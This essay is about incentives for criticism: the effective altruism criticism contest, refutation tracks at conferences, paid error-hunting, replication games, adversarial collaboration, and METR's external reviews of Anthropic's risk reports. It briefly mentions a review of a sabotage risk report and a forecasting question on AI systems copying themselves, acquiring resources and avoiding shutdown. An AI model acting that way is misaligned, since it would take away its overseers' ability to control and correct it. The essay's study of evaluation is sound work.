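Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, offered $100,000 in prizes for critical work on effective altruism. They thought good criticism was in short supply, partly because checking other people's facts brings little glory. They also hoped to counter pluralistic ignorance about how sceptical other people were. The main prizes were $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000, and work likely to change the movement's course very significantly could win an extra $100,000. Entrants could stay anonymous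 or ask for money in advance.

The contest attracted 341 entries, and the judges gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Nobody won the extra $100,000. The average entry therefore earned about $350, or $23 an hour for a critique that took 15 hours. If the critic also had a 2% chance of losing a grant worth 1,800 hours of work, the expected loss was another 36 hours, which reduces the average prize to about $7 an hour. Prizes of this size may reward critics with little to lose, but they can't protect anyone from an offended funder. Some entrants protected themselves by staying anonymous, and two of the three runners-up that assessed particular organisations came from anonymous accounts.

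Other people had criticisms but did not enter. *Crowdsourced Criticisms* reports some gathered by approaching people at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. It suggests that people might not enter because they are too busy, do not know whether a problem is real, or do not want to be accountable for a criticism that proves unpopular or wrong.

The main complaint about the contest was that it favoured comfortable criticism. Zvi's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), itself an entry, went through the judging criteria line by line. An entry could count as critical even if it concluded that the work it examined was broadly correct, and the organisers preferred specific, realistic suggestions. Zvi inferred that the organisers welcomed criticism of the movement's tactics, and mostly of its strategy, as long as the critic accepted its basic framework, which Zvi summarised in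 21 assumptions. The judges gave the post $1,000, although many disagreed with parts of it. Zvi later called the post largely a failed experiment that had not changed minds. Another forum user counted only four winning essays that criticised effective altruism as a whole.

But the judges did reward criticism of powerful people. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of an influential forecast of AI progress by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. Nuño Sempere won $5,000 for arguing that the $200 million Open Philanthropy spent on criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants for global health. Open Philanthropy's chief of staff was on the judging panel. One panellist suspected that entries attacking the movement's foundations tended to make fewer practical recommendations, because doing either takes a lot of work. If so, a preference for practical advice would count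 against fundamental criticism even if the judges were not defensive.

In the contest's best-known failure, the judges gave no prize to the pseudonymous essay that had warned about Sam Bankman-Fried's money. The contest's own funding came from a programme of the FTX Future Fund, his grant-making organisation. One judge later included the essay, after some hesitation, in a list of entries worth reading. A prize would have brought it more readers before FTX collapsed, but it contained no evidence of fraud.

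At least one entry affected a charity evaluator's plans. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell had overestimated how long the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms would last. GiveWell agreed that allowing for more decay would make the treatment look less cost-effective, and said that making that change earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. Even the lower figure is almost 17 times the contest's total prize money. The judges were less sure that the entrants had modelled the decay correctly, and the entry won only $1,000. The three might have written it without a contest.

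One winning entry stayed private because the judges accepted that this would lead to a better outcome. They encouraged its author, Sempere, to report within 12 months how the organisation it criticised had responded, or to publish the critique if the organisation had not dealt with the main points. The prospect of publication makes such a critique harder to ignore than an ordinary private note.

A judge who read 170 entries reported in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that most people made the same points, some of which dated from 2011. The judge also thought fundamental criticism changes people gradually over about three years, by which time they have forgotten where they read it. If so, nobody could tell whether a contest had slowly changed the movement or had no effect. The judge also noticed that the contest led people to present ordinary disagreements and suggested improvements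 as formal criticisms, so they sounded more hostile than they perhaps were.

### A conference track for refutations

Criticism could be rewarded with publications, which academics need more than prizes. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would give researchers a prestigious publication for showing that a published paper was wrong or misleading.

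Critics currently get little credit. For example, one researcher found that a new method for training neural networks had beaten a widely used rival only because its inventors had tuned the rival badly. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this, so reported it only on Twitter. Conferences have no power to make authors withdraw a flawed paper, and their reviewers get only a few weeks to check one, whereas a critic writing for the new track could take much longer.

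Under the proposal, reviewers would ask whether a critique was correct, was backed by evidence others could check, addressed a central part of the original paper, and would help future research. They would also consider how influential the original was and how much the critique changed the field's understanding of it. They would reject quibbles, papers that only complained about missing credit, and attacks on people. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticised, much as journals link corrections.

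The criticised authors would be able to respond, and reviewers might check that they had already had a fair chance to do so. Schaeffer and colleagues thought conferences should probably invite these authors to take part in the review "in a unique capacity", but did not say what that meant. Publishing the authors' reply would help readers, but letting them vote on whether to accept the critique would be much riskier, since they have an interest in rejecting it.

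One objection to the track is that the main tracks already accept important refutations, one of which has won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such papers are often harder to get accepted, because reviewers either don't care about the original work or have ties to it. Another objection is that the track would encourage petty or hostile submissions. Refutations can also be mistaken. Researchers who challenged a method for protecting image classifiers from attack later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues would rely on strict reviewing and replies from the original authors to limit these problems.

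Schaeffer and colleagues wrote several of the refutations they cited as examples, so they would benefit from the track they proposed, and they also know from experience how hard it is to publish such work. When they wrote, no major machine learning conference had an official process for critiques. Smaller projects, such as the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, mostly check whether other people can repeat a result. Schaeffer and colleagues also wanted the track to cover results that anyone can repeat but that don't mean what the authors say.

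That would suit many disputes about AI safety tests, but the track would cover only papers published at machine learning conferences. Companies often describe their safety tests in their own reports, and many safety researchers publish on forums. A critic of that work would still have nowhere to earn academic credit. Favouring critiques of influential papers would also leave obscure papers unchecked, even if a company relied on one of them.

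### Paying people to find errors

Some software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws in their products. In 2024, Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues applied the idea to research. Their programme, ERROR, pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential paper, plus a bonus that increases with the seriousness of the errors found. The paper's authors also receive a small payment for cooperating, and more if the reviewer finds nothing serious. Elson's team planned to check 100 papers in four years.

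The payments cover the critic's time, and the authors' agreement makes resentment less likely. But authors who know their data are badly flawed can refuse to take part, so the programme is likely to miss some of the worst papers. The bonus encourages reviewers to keep looking after a quick first check, but also to exaggerate what they find, so someone else has to judge how serious each error is.

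The Institute for Replication, led by the economist Abel Brodeur at the University of Ottawa, mainly offers credit. At its "replication games", small teams rerun a published paper's analysis and test whether the result holds under reasonable changes to it. Participants can become co-authors of a large joint paper. The 2024 version covered 110 recent articles from leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. The teams could reproduce the published numbers for more than 85% of the articles. They found coding errors in about a quarter, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. About 70% of the statistically significant results stayed significant when the teams varied the analysis.

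These numbers suggest that mistakes are common even in leading journals but usually don't overturn the result. Checking many papers from the same journals also protects critics from the suspicion that Orzach modelled, because a team that checks papers as part of a general programme has an innocent reason for checking each one.

This would be harder to apply to AI safety because the method needs data and code. An outside team could rerun a published benchmark on public models, but it could not reproduce a company's experiment on an unreleased model.

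### Opponents who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree choose a test together before they know its result. This makes it harder for either side to blame an unwelcome result on a biased method. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice and used it in a dispute about money and happiness. In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton had found that daily happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. The two sides reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as a neutral participant. In a joint paper in 2023, they reported that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth or so of people.

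Collaborators can learn from each other without agreeing. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an eight-week project. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe that permanently ruined humanity's prospects by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%. Both groups changed their estimates only slightly. But they identified questions whose answers would change their minds, including whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

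An adversarial collaboration gives a critic a publication and makes the other researcher a partner instead of an enemy. But it is slow, and it requires both sides to admit that they disagree. A junior researcher who has told only friends that a senior colleague's work is worthless can't propose a collaboration without revealing that opinion to the colleague.

### Why Larks stopped reviewing

An evaluator who reviews a whole field every year is less likely to seem hostile to any one group. Larks did this for AI safety for six years and then stopped. Larks (2022) explained in *Larks's Quick takes* that the reviews took a great deal of time, and that Larks was busy, had many conflicts of interest by then, and no longer needed the reviews to stay involved in the community.

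Larks also thought small donors had less need of the reviews because large funders such as Open Philanthropy and FTX now dominated the field. A large funder that already supported an organisation might give less when a small donor gave more, so the small donor's choice hardly mattered. If the large funders had considered and rejected an organisation, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong. And if they had never heard of an organisation, Larks probably couldn't help either.

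Sempere suggested a research assistant and argued that the reviews could still influence the large funders. Ozzie Gooen agreed that the reviews might be more useful than ever, because people were now making more decisions about AI safety, though Larks's time had also become more valuable. FTX collapsed less than three months later, so small donors' choices may have begun to matter more again.

Larks later described the reviews as painful work whose benefits were hard to see. Forum voters gave them many points, but gave as many to posts that took much less effort. Some donors said the reviews had helped them, though sometimes years afterwards and without saying how much. Larks learned only long afterwards that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned one of them. One reader offered to consider paying for the past reviews and commissioning new ones for 2022 and 2023, but by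 then Larks had stopped writing them.

No charity evaluator has covered AI safety as fully as GiveWell covers the charities it recommends. GiveWell serves thousands of donors who can't investigate charities themselves, whereas a few large funders pay for most AI safety research and have their own staff to assess it. Those funders have shown little interest in paying for a separate evaluator. People with enough expertise to run one can usually work for a funder or do research, and many are friends with the people they would be assessing. Researchers also disagree about what would make AI safer, so an evaluator would have no agreed measure like the cost of saving a life.

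### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies can commission criticism by inviting outsiders to review their work. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In these reviews, METR examines the evidence and gives its opinion.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it had removed from the public version, so METR could judge whether those passages mattered. METR warned, however, that its methods at the time would not stop a company that was trying to mislead it. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

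METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the small sample and how the questions were framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated it fully.

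Researchers seldom publish criticism like this about each other. It names the organisation and explains what is wrong with a particular piece of safety research. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to keep it private.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was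 occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

METR published that verdict on 5 November together with a larger study, "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026". For about 11 weeks, its staff had studied the company's data on training and computing power, examined test results for unreleased models and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, but was very unsure of that number.

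Access to Anthropic's new, unreleased models affected METR's estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included those models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Employees' impressions could also have misled an outsider. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had answered them casually and a company does not necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do.

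### Who decides what readers see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November study, but METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's statement of these terms in German. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

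Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

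His argument is reasonable, but it leaves other researchers unable to correct METR. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR also saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in its conclusion. Outside experts might have resolved some of this uncertainty, but Zvi noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of those obstacles.

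METR had used similar terms in an earlier study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over its public report, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. These terms protect an evaluator's opinions better than its evidence, because a company can't make METR call a safety test sound but can stop it from publishing the non-public facts that would show readers why the test is unsound.

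METR does not depend on AI companies for money. It is funded by donations, takes no payment for its reviews and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But METR acknowledges that the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, which it needs for its research. A company that disliked a review could refuse to cooperate on the next one.

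METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with the companies influenced how it carried out the study and which redactions it contested, and that METR left out some unflattering claims. Few critics admit to this kind of self-censorship. The admission makes METR more trustworthy, but readers still can't know what the missing claims were.

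METR's criticisms of the February and August reports are better evidence of its independence than the November study alone. METR said that the February report did not support its conclusion and that the August report understated the acceleration. Both statements embarrassed Anthropic, whose cooperation METR needed. The November study's main finding was not clearly bad for Anthropic, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast as before.

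The reviews may also have influenced Anthropic's decisions. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Based on the November study, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Five days after METR published the study, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. McCandlish had already promised a company report on the subject, so Anthropic might have announced this anyway.

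Because Anthropic had agreed in advance to let METR publish its conclusions, METR could say that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. An academic peer could not have found this, because the evidence was inside the company. An employee might have known but would have needed permission to publish. If such reviews become routine, companies will find it harder to punish a critical evaluator, because readers will notice if the reviews stop.
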